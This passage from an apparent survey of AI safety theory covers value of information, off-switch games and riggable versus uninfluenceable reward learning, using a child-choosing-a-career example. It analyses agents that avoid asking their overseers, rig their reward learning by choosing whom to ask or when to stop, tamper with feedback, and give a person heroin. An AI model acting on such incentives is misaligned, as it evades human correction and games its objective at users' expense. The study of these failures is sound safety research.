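Newer systems use the same idea with language models. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of acting now as the child does, as the highest expected utility of any available action. Its agent asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. The paper compares this method with the common practice of asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, which ignores how serious a mistake would be. One test was a guessing game worth 1 point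 for naming an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. Across all tasks and levels of burden per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Both this agent and the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one question ahead. That assistant can also account for corrections a user might make after it acts. If corrections take little effort, it often calculates that asking first has no advantage, much as a child who could easily change careers would have less reason to consult its relatives.

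Stopping rules based on information ignore the payoffs. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that show a person two or more possible movements and ask which is best. (The "easy" in the title refers to questions that people find easy to answer, not to easy rewards.) The robot scores each question by its expected information gain minus its cost, and asks the one with the highest score. Information gain is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. According to Theorem 3, the robot should stop if and only if every available question has a negative score.

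For the child, the two measures give quite different values to the same 80% answer:

| Present estimate b | Expected gain in reward | Expected gain in information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.18 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 bits |

A child that follows the information rule is just as curious when b is 0.8 as when it is 0.2. If a question that settles the matter must provide more than 0.3 bits to be worth asking, the child asks whenever b is between about 0.05 and 0.95. It doesn't stop sooner on the easy side, and rescaling the banker reward wouldn't change when it stops. This may appeal to a designer who doubts that the reward functions share a common scale. But the child will ask questions whose answers can't affect what it does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise information gain for this reason, and their assistant asked fewer questions and did better than a version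 that used it. It is also hard to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

The stopping rule is also not always optimal, because it can stop a robot too soon when the robot is fairly confident. Bıyık and colleagues' proof adds up the information from a further run of questions and shows that if the best next question isn't worth its cost, the whole run isn't either. But the proof fixes the length of the run in advance, and a robot can sometimes do better by deciding after each answer whether to continue. Suppose the child is at b = 0.8 and each 80% answer costs 0.2 bits. The next answer is worth only 0.182 bits, so by Theorem 3 the child should stop. If it asks anyway, and asks once more only if it hears "hard", it expects to gain 0.182 + 0.32 × 0.278 = 0.271 bits. It asks 1.32 questions on average, at a cost of 0.264 bits, so its expected net gain is 0.007 bits.

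In simulations with 100 artificial users, the rule stopped the questions close to the best moment in all four test environments, including a car and a robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues scored the moment of stopping by total information minus total cost, the quantity the rule is designed to maximise, so these results don't show whether the robot stopped at a good moment for the task itself. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) repeats the theorem for a robot that also learns from demonstrations.

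### Agents that would rather not learn

Good's theorem applies only to agents that meet its assumptions, and Neth argues that AI agents may well not meet them. For example, an agent might follow a decision theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. A simple version squares the probability of getting at least a given reward, which makes uncertain rewards count for less.

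A child that follows this version and goes straight into banking has a 0.5 chance of earning 10, which it values at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. Now suppose it could ask one free question first. If it hears "hard", it will choose medicine, because 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 is more than 0.2² × 10 = 0.4. Before asking, then, it has a 0.4 chance of earning 10, a 0.4 chance of earning 1 and a 0.2 chance of earning nothing. It values this at

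0.8² × 1 + 0.4² × (10 − 1) = 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.08

The child is better off by its own standard if it doesn't ask. Asking would lead one child in ten to hear "hard" by mistake and go into medicine when they should become a banker. A cautious child minds this risk of misleading evidence more than an ordinary one would.

Other agents don't have exact probabilities. A child might say only that b is between 0.3 and 0.7. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under plausible existing theories of how they should decide, though it notes that the result depends on how one treats a sequence of decisions.

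An agent may also doubt that it will handle the answer correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is too slow for many realistic problems, so real machines approximate it, and Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would know this about itself. Suppose the child at b = 0.5 thinks there is a small chance, ε, that it will panic on hearing "hard" and go into medicine, which would earn 0.8 instead of 2. Asking one question then has an expected reward of 5 − 0.6ε. Not asking has an expected reward of 5, so even a slight chance of panic makes asking the worse choice.

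### Hearing an answer and having to obey it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is an influential use of the theorem in AI safety. It describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision whether its action is good. *The Off-Switch Game* calls the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative value.

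The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain, and an example from Neth shows how small that reason can be. A robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that her benefit could be anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. The expected value is 40 if Rob books at once and 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if he lets Alice decide. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her reply will misrepresent what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking.

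This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because Rob has to do what Alice says. If he could hear her reply and then choose for himself, listening would never be worse than booking at once, though with a 2% error rate he would book the hotel whatever she said.

The child faces the same problem if it has to obey the first relative it asks. Half the time it hears "easy" and expects 8 from banking, and the other half it hears "hard" and expects 0.8 from medicine. The average is 4.4, which is less than the 5 it gets by not asking. The relatives would have to be right at least 10 times out of 11 for the child to be willing to obey their answer. So an agent with an unbiased estimate can profit from not asking if the answer would bind it, and it profits more when the reward it already favours is the easy one.

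In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), private information adds a further complication. The human and the AI assistant want the same thing, but each knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

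| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, because she knows the assistant asks only in that case.

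Garber and colleagues prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this setting, which says that if both players act optimally, giving either of them more information never lowers their expected payoff. But the extra information may lead the assistant to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The human can now decide better about the second type, but the rule she uses for it would give a poor result for the first, so the assistant handles the first type alone.

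A message channel can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one additional message changes its best policy from always asking permission to almost never asking. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to how much it values what people know. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't take the assistant's policy into account when she decides. Giving her more information can lower the payoff she shares with the assistant, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

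## Unriggable and uninfluenceable reward learning

In the running example, the child's estimate is always about one fixed fact, which career is right. But a designer chooses the rule that turns answers into an estimate, and that rule might not track any fixed fact. For example, it might let whoever answers first settle the estimate. Such a rule can keep the average estimate constant and still let the agent profit by not asking.

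Armstrong and colleagues distinguish uninfluenceable learning processes from unriggable ones. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent only learns about a fact it can't change. An unriggable process need only have the same expected final estimate of the reward under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

### The definitions in symbols

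An environment μ fixes the probability of each observation, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ that gives each μ a probability. After the complete history hₙ, the reward-learning process ρ gives the reward function R the probability P(R | hₙ, ρ).

The process ρ is uninfluenceable, given ξ, if there is some rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every R and every hₙ

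P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The first factor on the right is the probability that R is the correct reward function in environment μ. The second is the probability that the agent is in μ, given what it has seen. The agent's actions affect only the second factor, so they affect what it learns about its environment but not which reward function is correct there. In the running example, an environment consists of the right career plus the answer each relative would give. The rule η picks out the career, and b is the total probability of the environments where that career is banking.

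The definition of unriggable uses the average reward function after a complete history:

e(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R

For a child at b = 0.8, this is 0.8 times the banker reward function plus 0.2 times the doctor one. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history hₘ, the expected value

Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. With only two candidate reward functions, this means that no policy can change the expected final value of b.

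Substituting the first formula into the last one shows why every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Averaging P(μ | hₙ, ξ) over all the ways the history could continue gives the present probability, P(μ | hₘ, ξ), for the same reason that b averages to its present value. The result therefore doesn't depend on the policy.

### Two parents and three priors

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with the child who asks a parent. In their version, unlike the running example, the first answer permanently determines the child's reward function. The mother and the father can each say "banker" or "doctor", so there are four environments. The learning process is the same in every row of the table below, and only the child's prior changes.

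| Prior | Both say "banker" | Only the mother says "banker" | Only the father says "banker" | Both say "doctor" | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| The parents are independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents are known to disagree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents agree, η assigns the banker reward function to the first environment and the doctor reward function to the last. The child can learn which of the two environments it is in by asking either parent.

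If the parents' answers are independent, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. The choice of parent doesn't change the average, so the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that it is still influenceable. Their proof assumes that a suitable η exists and considers the environment where only the mother says "banker".

- If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it could be in this environment or in the one where both parents say "banker". The process makes it certain of banking, so η must assign the banker reward function to both environments.
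- If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", it could be in this environment or in the one where both parents say "doctor". The process makes it certain of medicine, so η must assign the doctor reward function to both of these.

In the environment where only the mother says "banker", both reward functions would therefore have to be certain, which is impossible. No career is right in that environment until the child chooses whom to ask.

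If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function applies. The child still asks her, because that gives it the banker reward function and a score of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives it the doctor reward function and a score of 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by 1 under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of guaranteed sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead to one if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

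The blog post *Reward function learning* splits unriggability into two requirements. The learning process must be Bayesian, meaning that the present estimate equals the expected later one, and it must not depend on the agent's policy. A robot that can flip its own switch between cooking and washing can't meet both. If it plans to flip the switch to "cook", a Bayesian estimate would already give cooking a probability of one, but that estimate depends on the robot's policy. If the estimate instead stays at one half until the switch moves, it doesn't depend on the policy, but it isn't Bayesian, because the robot can predict how it will change. In the post's example, the robot cooks two pizzas and only afterwards flips the switch to "cook", so that the pizzas count.

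### The same average without the same fact

Under both unriggable and uninfluenceable processes, the average reward function is a martingale whatever the agent does, so the martingale property alone doesn't distinguish them.

Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes differ in what the estimate predicts. A martingale that ends after a fixed number of steps equals the expected value of its final position. If the parents are independent, the child's estimate is 0.5 whichever parent it plans to ask, but it is the probability that the mother will say "banker" in one case and that the father will in the other. An unriggable process requires only that these two numbers match, while an uninfluenceable process requires that both estimates refer to the same fact, as b does in the running example.

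If a hundred children with independent parents all switch from asking the mother to asking the father, 25 future bankers become doctors, 25 future doctors become bankers, and the other 50 keep the same career. There are still 50 bankers, but half of the children have changed careers.

In medical research terms, the switch has an average treatment effect of zero but a large effect on individuals. Ryan Carey made this comparison in a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), suggesting that uninfluenceability resembles a zero effect in each individual case and the paper's weaker property resembles a zero effect on average.

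### A chess player that wants to lose

An agent can exploit this gap even if the process isn't riggable. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip determines both its side and its reward function. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent may choose to invert the rewards, which swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

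Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent inverts, so inverting doesn't change any average and the process is unriggable. But the agent would much rather invert, because deliberately losing at chess is far easier than winning. If it wins half the games it tries to win, its expected reward is about 0.5 without inverting and nearly 1 with it.

The average reward function doesn't capture this because it leaves out the connection between the reward and the side the agent plays. The two reward functions always add up to 1, so their average is 1/2 whoever wins. But it matters to the agent whether it gets the reward for white's victory when playing white or when playing black, and inverting reverses that in every game.

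### When an unriggable estimate is good enough

The earlier argument that a free question never lowers the child's expected reward requires only that b doesn't change on average and that the value of acting now is a convex function of b. Both can be true even if b doesn't track a fact, so under an unriggable process too, an agent that judges by its own estimate expects to do at least as well by asking a free question first as by acting at once. With independent parents, for instance, a child that asks nobody expects 5 from banking, and a child that asks either parent for free expects 5.5.

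This holds only if the answers don't change how much reward each task gives. If banks paid less to applicants who had asked around, the child could lose by asking even if the question itself was free. The chess example breaks this condition because the coin flip that sets the agent's reward also decides which side it plays, and therefore how easily it can bring about each result.

Task outcomes must also carry no information about the reward. Suppose a child at b = 0.5 can skip the questions and join a scheme that places applicants in banking or medicine at random, and its learning process then treats the placement as the right career. The average final estimate is still 0.5. But the child's career now always matches its reward function, so by its own estimate it expects 5.5, as if it had learned the truth, even though it has learned nothing about which career suits it. If it instead asked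 a relative who is right 80% of the time, with no penalty for asking, it would expect only 5, so it does better by not asking.

An uninfluenceable process doesn't need this second condition. If every outcome and every answer is evidence about one fixed fact, a free answer only adds evidence, which the child can always ignore.

### A coin flip in place of an answer

The random placement scheme is one case of a more general problem, in which the learning process accepts a random event in place of a person's answer. A designer might allow this for practical reasons, such as letting the agent pick one of the candidate rewards at random and continue working if nobody replies to its question.

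Suppose the child is at b = 0.5 and can give up 0.3 in reward for a definitive answer that is always right. It can also flip a fair coin without losing any reward, and its learning process treats the result as equally definitive. The coin gives each reward function a probability of one half, just as the answer does, so the process is unriggable.

| Plan | Nominal value | True value |
|---|---|---|
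| Go into banking at once | 5 | 5 |
| Pay 0.3 for the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Flip the coin | 5.5 | 2.75 |

After the coin flip, the child is certain of its reward function and chooses the matching career, so its nominal value is again 5.5. This beats asking by 0.3, the penalty for the question. But whichever career is right, the coin picks it only half the time, so the child's true value is half of 5.5, which is less than it would have got by going straight into banking.

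The coin never has a higher true value than acting at once. Suppose the coin lands on "banker" with probability b, so that it leaves the average unchanged wherever the child starts. The child then goes into banking with probability b, where its true expected reward is 10b, and into medicine with probability 1 − b, where it is 1 − b. The true value of flipping is

b × 10b + (1 − b) × (1 − b)

This is a weighted average of what the two careers are worth, so it can't exceed the better of them. At b = 0.5, it is 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75.

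When asking carries no penalty, a definitive answer has the same nominal value as the coin, 5.5, but an answer that leaves some doubt, such as one from an 80% relative, is worth less. Reducing the penalty for asking may therefore not be enough to stop an agent from using a coin, because the coin also offers certainty.

### What extra information does

An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns something new. The two parents are equally likely to say "banker" only if the two environments where they disagree are equally likely. If the parents are independent, that equality is a coincidence, and almost any news about one parent breaks it.

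Suppose the child finds its mother's diary, which shows with 90% reliability what she would say. If the diary points to "banker", asking her has a nominal value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. If it points to "doctor", the value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the child asks its mother if the diary points to "banker" and its father if it points to "doctor". The average nominal value is (9.1 + 5.5) / 2 = 7.3, up from 5.5 without the diary. The child's chance of ending up with the banker reward function rises from 50% to (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 70%.

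If the parents agree, the same diary is evidence about both of them. The child then expects either 9.1 or 1.9 no matter which parent it asks, and the average is still 5.5. The child learns something about the right career from the diary but can't use it to choose which career is right.

*Reward function learning* uses a similar case to explain why unriggability depends on what the agent knows. A robot can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random, and the first answer is final. The process is unriggable until the robot learns that the adult would say "cook". After that, no single estimate is right for both plans. If the robot's estimate for cooking stays at one half, the robot can predict that asking the adult will raise it to 1. If the estimate moves to 1 straight away, asking the infant will lower it to one half on average.

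The coin has the same weakness. Computers usually generate random numbers with a fixed formula, so an agent might work out in advance how its coin will land. It could then flip the coin only when it expects "banker", and ask otherwise. Its nominal value would be (10 + 5.2) / 2 = 7.6, and its average final estimate would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. This is the selective behaviour that the original worry was about, and it works here, but only by the agent's own estimate. The true value is (5 + 5.2) / 2 = 5.1, slightly less than the 5.2 it would get by always asking.

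### The uninfluenceable equivalent and its catch

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a result that seems to make the distinction less important. According to their Theorem 4, for every unriggable process ρ there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, possibly with a larger set of environments and a new prior, such that

- every action leads to the same observations with the same probabilities, and
- the average reward function after every history is the same.

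An agent's nominal value depends only on these two things, so the same policies are best under both processes. An observer could not tell from the agent's behaviour alone which process it was using.

The catch is that the fact uncovered by ρ′ may have little to do with what people meant. The proof starts from the initial average reward function. For each question the agent could ask, it then adds the change that the answer would make to that average. Take the independent parents, and write B for the banker reward function and D for the doctor one. The average starts at ½B + ½D, and an answer of "banker" changes it by ½B − ½D. If both parents would say "banker", the proof adds this change twice:

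½B + ½D + 2 × (½B − ½D) = 3/2 B − 1/2 D

If the parents would disagree, the two changes cancel. After the child has asked one parent, it still doesn't know what the other would have said. The changes from the other parent's possible answers therefore average to zero, and only the answer the child heard affects its estimate. This is why the new process matches the old one.

| Environment | Reward function in the proof | Another that works equally well |
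|---|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" | 3/2 B − 1/2 D | 2B |
| The parents disagree | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | 0 |
| Both parents say "doctor" | 3/2 D − 1/2 B | 2D |

Suppose the mother says "banker". The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first two rows is B in both columns, as it should be. But neither parent asked for any of these mixtures. When both say "banker", the first version rewards the child with 15 for going into banking and penalizes it 0.5 for going into medicine. Under the second version, nothing the child does affects its reward if its parents disagree.

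Some equivalents also need impossible environments. In one variant, the parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and then the child sees both answers. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in, and the contradiction from the earlier proof returns. Armstrong and colleagues avoid it by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments are equally likely, and together they predict exactly what the child would see in the original setup.

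The theorem therefore doesn't help with the coin. When the coin replaces the father, the child still earns 2.75 by the reward function it was meant to learn. There is an equivalent process in which the coin flip does reveal something about the reward, but the child's 5.5 is its true value only under a mixture constructed to fit the original process.

### Reward tampering

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same danger under the name "feedback tampering", in which an agent influences the feedback that trains its reward function. In an example close to stopping questions early, an agent prevents the user from giving more feedback while it goes on exploiting a faulty reward function.

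They look for such incentives with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The feedback may be a target for tampering if a path runs from one of the agent's actions, through the feedback, to its reward without passing through a later action. If every path from the feedback to the reward passes through a later action, the agent can use the feedback only as information. In the running example, an answer affects the child's reward only by changing which career it chooses, unless the parents are known to disagree, in which case the answer changes the reward function itself.

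Armstrong and colleagues describe a riggable process as "akin to" one with a feedback tampering incentive. The match is inexact because the diagrams show which causes could matter, but not whether their effects average out. The diagrams would also flag the coin flip, even though that process is unriggable, because the result directly changes the child's reward function.

Armstrong showed how to translate between the two frameworks. Everitt and Hutter split each observation into data, which inform the agent about its reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. The learning process ρ corresponds to Everitt and Hutter's rule for estimating the reward from the data. The environment μ corresponds to their environment together with the user's true reward function, because to the agent, the user's wishes are another unknown part of the world.

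A revised version of Everitt and Hutter's paper describes uninfluenceable learning, a name it credits to Armstrong and colleagues, as learning whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does. By the definitions above, that is only unriggability. The designs the paper then describes do meet the stricter standard of uninfluenceability. In one, direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and uses the user's data as evidence about it.

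*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" for people whose wishes may change over time. In that paper, the term means that a person's wishes develop with the same probabilities under every policy as they would if the AI did nothing. This definition also compares probabilities rather than individual cases, so a reversal like the chess player's could satisfy it.

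Everitt and Hutter show that a direct learner's only reason to affect the user's data is to make them more informative. Their assumptions are much like the conditions for stopping: the data must not directly affect the state of the world or the rewards, and the states must carry no separate information about the reward function. Under these assumptions, the agent has no incentive to cut off the answers, but it may seek too many. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about what the user wants.

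### "Ask the infant" is also uninfluenceable

An agent can't manipulate an uninfluenceable learning process, but the process can still learn the wrong thing. In the example with the adult and the infant, a designer could make the process uninfluenceable by having the robot learn what the adult wants. But *Reward function learning* warns that "ask the infant" is also uninfluenceable, because what the infant would say is a fact about the environment too. A process that learns what the adult wants and then aims for the opposite is also uninfluenceable, as is one that never learns anything.

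The coin could pass the test in the same way. If a designer ignored the relatives and declared that the right career is whatever the coin shows, the process would be uninfluenceable. The child's nominal and true values would then agree under the declared reward function, but both would be irrelevant.

Even a designer who picks the right fact has to tell the agent how the evidence relates to it. Everitt and Hutter describe a small world with an expert and a fool, and an agent whose model gives their answers equal weight. The agent may ask both and average what they say. It can't discover this mistake from its own data, because it never observes the intended reward. Similarly, nobody tells the child which career was right, so unless it learns that some other way, it can't check its 80% figure against how often its relatives are wrong. A direct learner may also ignore a genuine correction if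 its model wrongly treats it as uninformative.

The hardest objection is that people's preferences may not be fixed. One participant in the discussion under *Reward function learning* argued that when an AI asks people what they want, both the AI and the people learn about those preferences, and the people also form new ones. In this view, forming new preferences is essential because human preferences are often incomplete or contradictory, but it also gives the AI an opening for manipulation. Another participant replied that the part of the AI that learns values needn't predict how its questions will change people. It could act on its best current guess and accept whatever changes people make. If it also obeyed the rule that no series of questions can be expected to move its estimate in a chosen direction, it would have no reason to steer the answers. That rule is the definition of unriggable,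 as the first participant pointed out, and the chess player obeys it too.

According to the post, almost any process based on human feedback is influenceable and riggable, but designers might tolerate a little rigging in return for other benefits. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that processes people can modify while the agent is running are almost certain to be riggable, and that avoiding this would mean settling a great deal rigorously in advance. They leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to correct.

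## Update rules that reward stopping at the right moment

Some simple, reasonable-looking rules for turning answers into an estimate are riggable, and they let the child raise its nominal value just by choosing when to stop asking. Suppose at first that every relative answers by flipping a fair coin. The answers then carry no information about the right career, so any gain must come from the rule.

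### When the last answer counts

Suppose each new answer replaces the one before it, as when a machine follows a person's most recent instruction. A child with up to three questions stops at the first "easy". It misses out only if all three answers are "hard", which has probability 1/8, so it ends up certain of the easy reward with probability 7/8. Its nominal value is

7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 1 = 8.875

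A child who asks only once gets 5.5. If the first answer counts instead of the last, the chance of ending on "easy" stays at 1/2 because later answers change nothing.

Under the last-answer rule, the child's estimate is no longer a martingale after the first question. The estimate is 1 if the child has just heard "easy" and 0 if it has just heard "hard", but in both cases the expected estimate after another question is 1/2. Asking again therefore lowers a high estimate on average and raises a low one, so the child asks again only when its estimate is low.

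If the child fixes the number of questions in advance, its final estimate still averages 1/2. A designer who tested the rule with exactly three questions every time would find no bias. The bias appears only when the child can hear an answer before deciding whether to ask another question.

The problem remains even when the relatives are more accurate. If they are right 80% of the time, the child ends on "easy" with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 when banking is right and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 when medicine is right. The average is 0.74, up from the child's starting probability of 0.5.

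The child could even go into banking first and then keep asking relatives until one of them said "easy". The robot in *Reward function learning* similarly cooked its pizzas before flipping the switch.

### When the estimate is the share of "easy" answers

Averaging the answers looks safer, because no single answer can overturn all the others. Suppose the child's estimate is the share of answers so far that were "easy". It can ask up to three questions, and it stops as soon as the share is at least one half. The relatives are flipping coins again, so the average final estimate is

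1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 0 = 2/3

The terms stand for "easy", "hard, easy", "hard, hard, easy" and three "hard" answers.

Suppose a of the first n answers were "easy". The next answer adds 1/2 to a on average, so the expected next share is (a + 1/2) / (n + 1). The martingale condition requires this to equal the present share, a/n, which happens only when that share is one half. Otherwise, the share tends to move toward one half. If the first answer is "easy", for example, the share is 1 and the expected next share is 0.75.

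A Bayesian child that knew about the coins would stay at 0.5. A closer comparison is a Bayesian child that wants to know what share of all its relatives would say "easy" and at first considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a of the n answers so far are "easy", Laplace's rule of succession gives its estimate as (a + 1) / (n + 2), which is the running share with one imaginary answer of each kind added. The table shows both estimates for a child that stops at the same points as before.

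| Answers | Chance with fair coins | Running share | Chance the Bayesian child expects | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| hard, easy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| hard, hard, easy | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 2/5 |
| hard, hard, hard | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| **Average** | | **2/3** | | **1/2** |

The Bayesian child predicts each answer with the same estimate that it then updates. After two "hard" answers, it gives a third a probability of 3/4, so it doesn't expect the next answer to raise its estimate on average. The running share isn't tied to a prediction in this way. It would average 11/18, or about 0.61, even if the answers came with the probabilities that the Bayesian child expects.

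### The Chow–Robbins game

With no limit on questions, the running-share rule becomes a well-known problem in probability. *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question* (Medina and Zeilberger, 2009) describes it as a game in which a player tosses a fair coin repeatedly, may stop at any time, and receives the share of heads so far. Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins introduced it in 1964.

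A simple plan is to stop as soon as heads outnumber tails. The player then does what the gambler did when he quit as soon as he was ahead by 1, and is certain to stop eventually. The chance of stopping after one toss is 1/2, after three tosses 1/8 and after five tosses 1/16, so the expected share of heads is

1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 2/3 + 1/16 × 3/5 + … = π/4 ≈ 0.785

The best plan does slightly better. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) proves that its value lies between 0.792953 and 0.792956. A child that uses the running share can therefore raise its average estimate from 0.5 to about 0.793 by listening to coin flips. It gets more than half of that gain from its first three questions.

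To compute the value, let V(a, n) be the expected payoff under best play after a heads in n tosses. The player either stops or tosses again:

V(a, n) = max( a/n, [V(a, n + 1) + V(a + 1, n + 1)] / 2 )

The usual way to solve such an equation is to work backwards from the last toss. This game has no last toss, so Häggström and Wästlund started from ten million tosses and worked backwards twice, once with a value that was certainly too low and once with one that was certainly too high. For the low value, they used the fact that a player whose share is below one half can always wait for it to return to one half. For the high value, they imagined a player who could see every future toss and pick the best moment to stop.

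A player who starts with heads should stop at once, because the share of heads can't exceed 100%. With two heads and one tail, stopping earns 2/3, but Medina and Zeilberger found that continuing is worth more than 0.6693. The player should stop at 5 heads to 3 tails and continue at 6 to 4. At 16 to 12, stopping earns 0.5714286, while continuing earns at most 0.5714278. Larry Shepp showed that in a long game, the share needed for stopping after n tosses falls towards one half, approaching 1/2 + 0.42/√n. Häggström and Wästlund left a few positions undecided, starting with 116 to 104. *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* (2022) later offered a solution that doesn't depend on checking positions one by one.

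The best player stops only when heads are ahead, so the average lead at that moment is positive. By the optional stopping theorem, the average lead would be zero if the expected number of tosses were finite. The expected number of tosses must therefore be infinite, and a child who followed this plan to the end might have to keep tossing for a very long time.

### When the estimate waits for a question

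An agent can also gain by never asking, if its estimate leaves out what it already knows about the answer. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained on a grid did this, and the post *Cake, or death!* explains the reasoning with a small numerical example. An agent thinks its programmer is equally likely to want cake or death. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it earns 1 for each item of the kind the programmer wants. Asking the programmer loses it no reward and would tell it which kind that is.

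If the agent can't predict the programmer's answer, asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 and not asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks. If it works out that the programmer would say "cake", asking is worth only 1. But its estimate stays at 50:50 until it asks, so by that estimate not asking is still worth 1.5, and it produces three deaths without asking. More generally, if the chance of hearing "cake" is p, asking is worth 3 − 2p, so the agent asks only if p is below 75%.

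The child behaves the same way if its estimate stays at 0.5 until it gets a definitive answer. Let q be its forecast, the probability it assigns to hearing "easy" if it asks.

| Forecast q | Ask | Don't ask, estimate stays at 0.5 | Don't ask, estimate equals the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 5 | 9 |

Asking is worth 10q + (1 − q), so a child that doesn't update its estimate until it asks will ask only if q is above 4/9. This means it seeks good news and avoids bad news. A child whose estimate already equals its forecast never loses by asking.

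The estimate stops being a martingale when the child asks the question. With a forecast of 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 before the question and 0.2 on average after it. The child can foresee this fall and avoids it by not asking. *Cake, or death!* would remove the incentive by requiring, in effect, that the learning process be unriggable. A reader of the post noticed that the difficulty disappears if a possible world includes what the programmer would say if asked, and not only what actually happens. The answer is then a fact about the world even if the programmer never gives it, and the agent can update on it without asking.

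Bayes' rule doesn't protect the child if its plans use knowledge that its estimate ignores. Suppose its learning process treats every relative as 80% reliable, but the child has discovered that they all answer by flipping coins. It now expects the count of "easy" minus "hard" answers to behave like the gambler's total, so it can plan to reach b = 0.8 every time instead of only 62.5% of the time.

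### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. In the earlier example of the penalised question, the child lost 1 by asking its mother, but asked her anyway because it preferred a nominal value of 9 to one of 1.

A reader of the post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* (where "unbiased" means unriggable) proposed a more harmful example. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 under either conclusion, but the agent compares the 5 it would get by giving the drug with the 1 it would get by asking, so it gives the drug.

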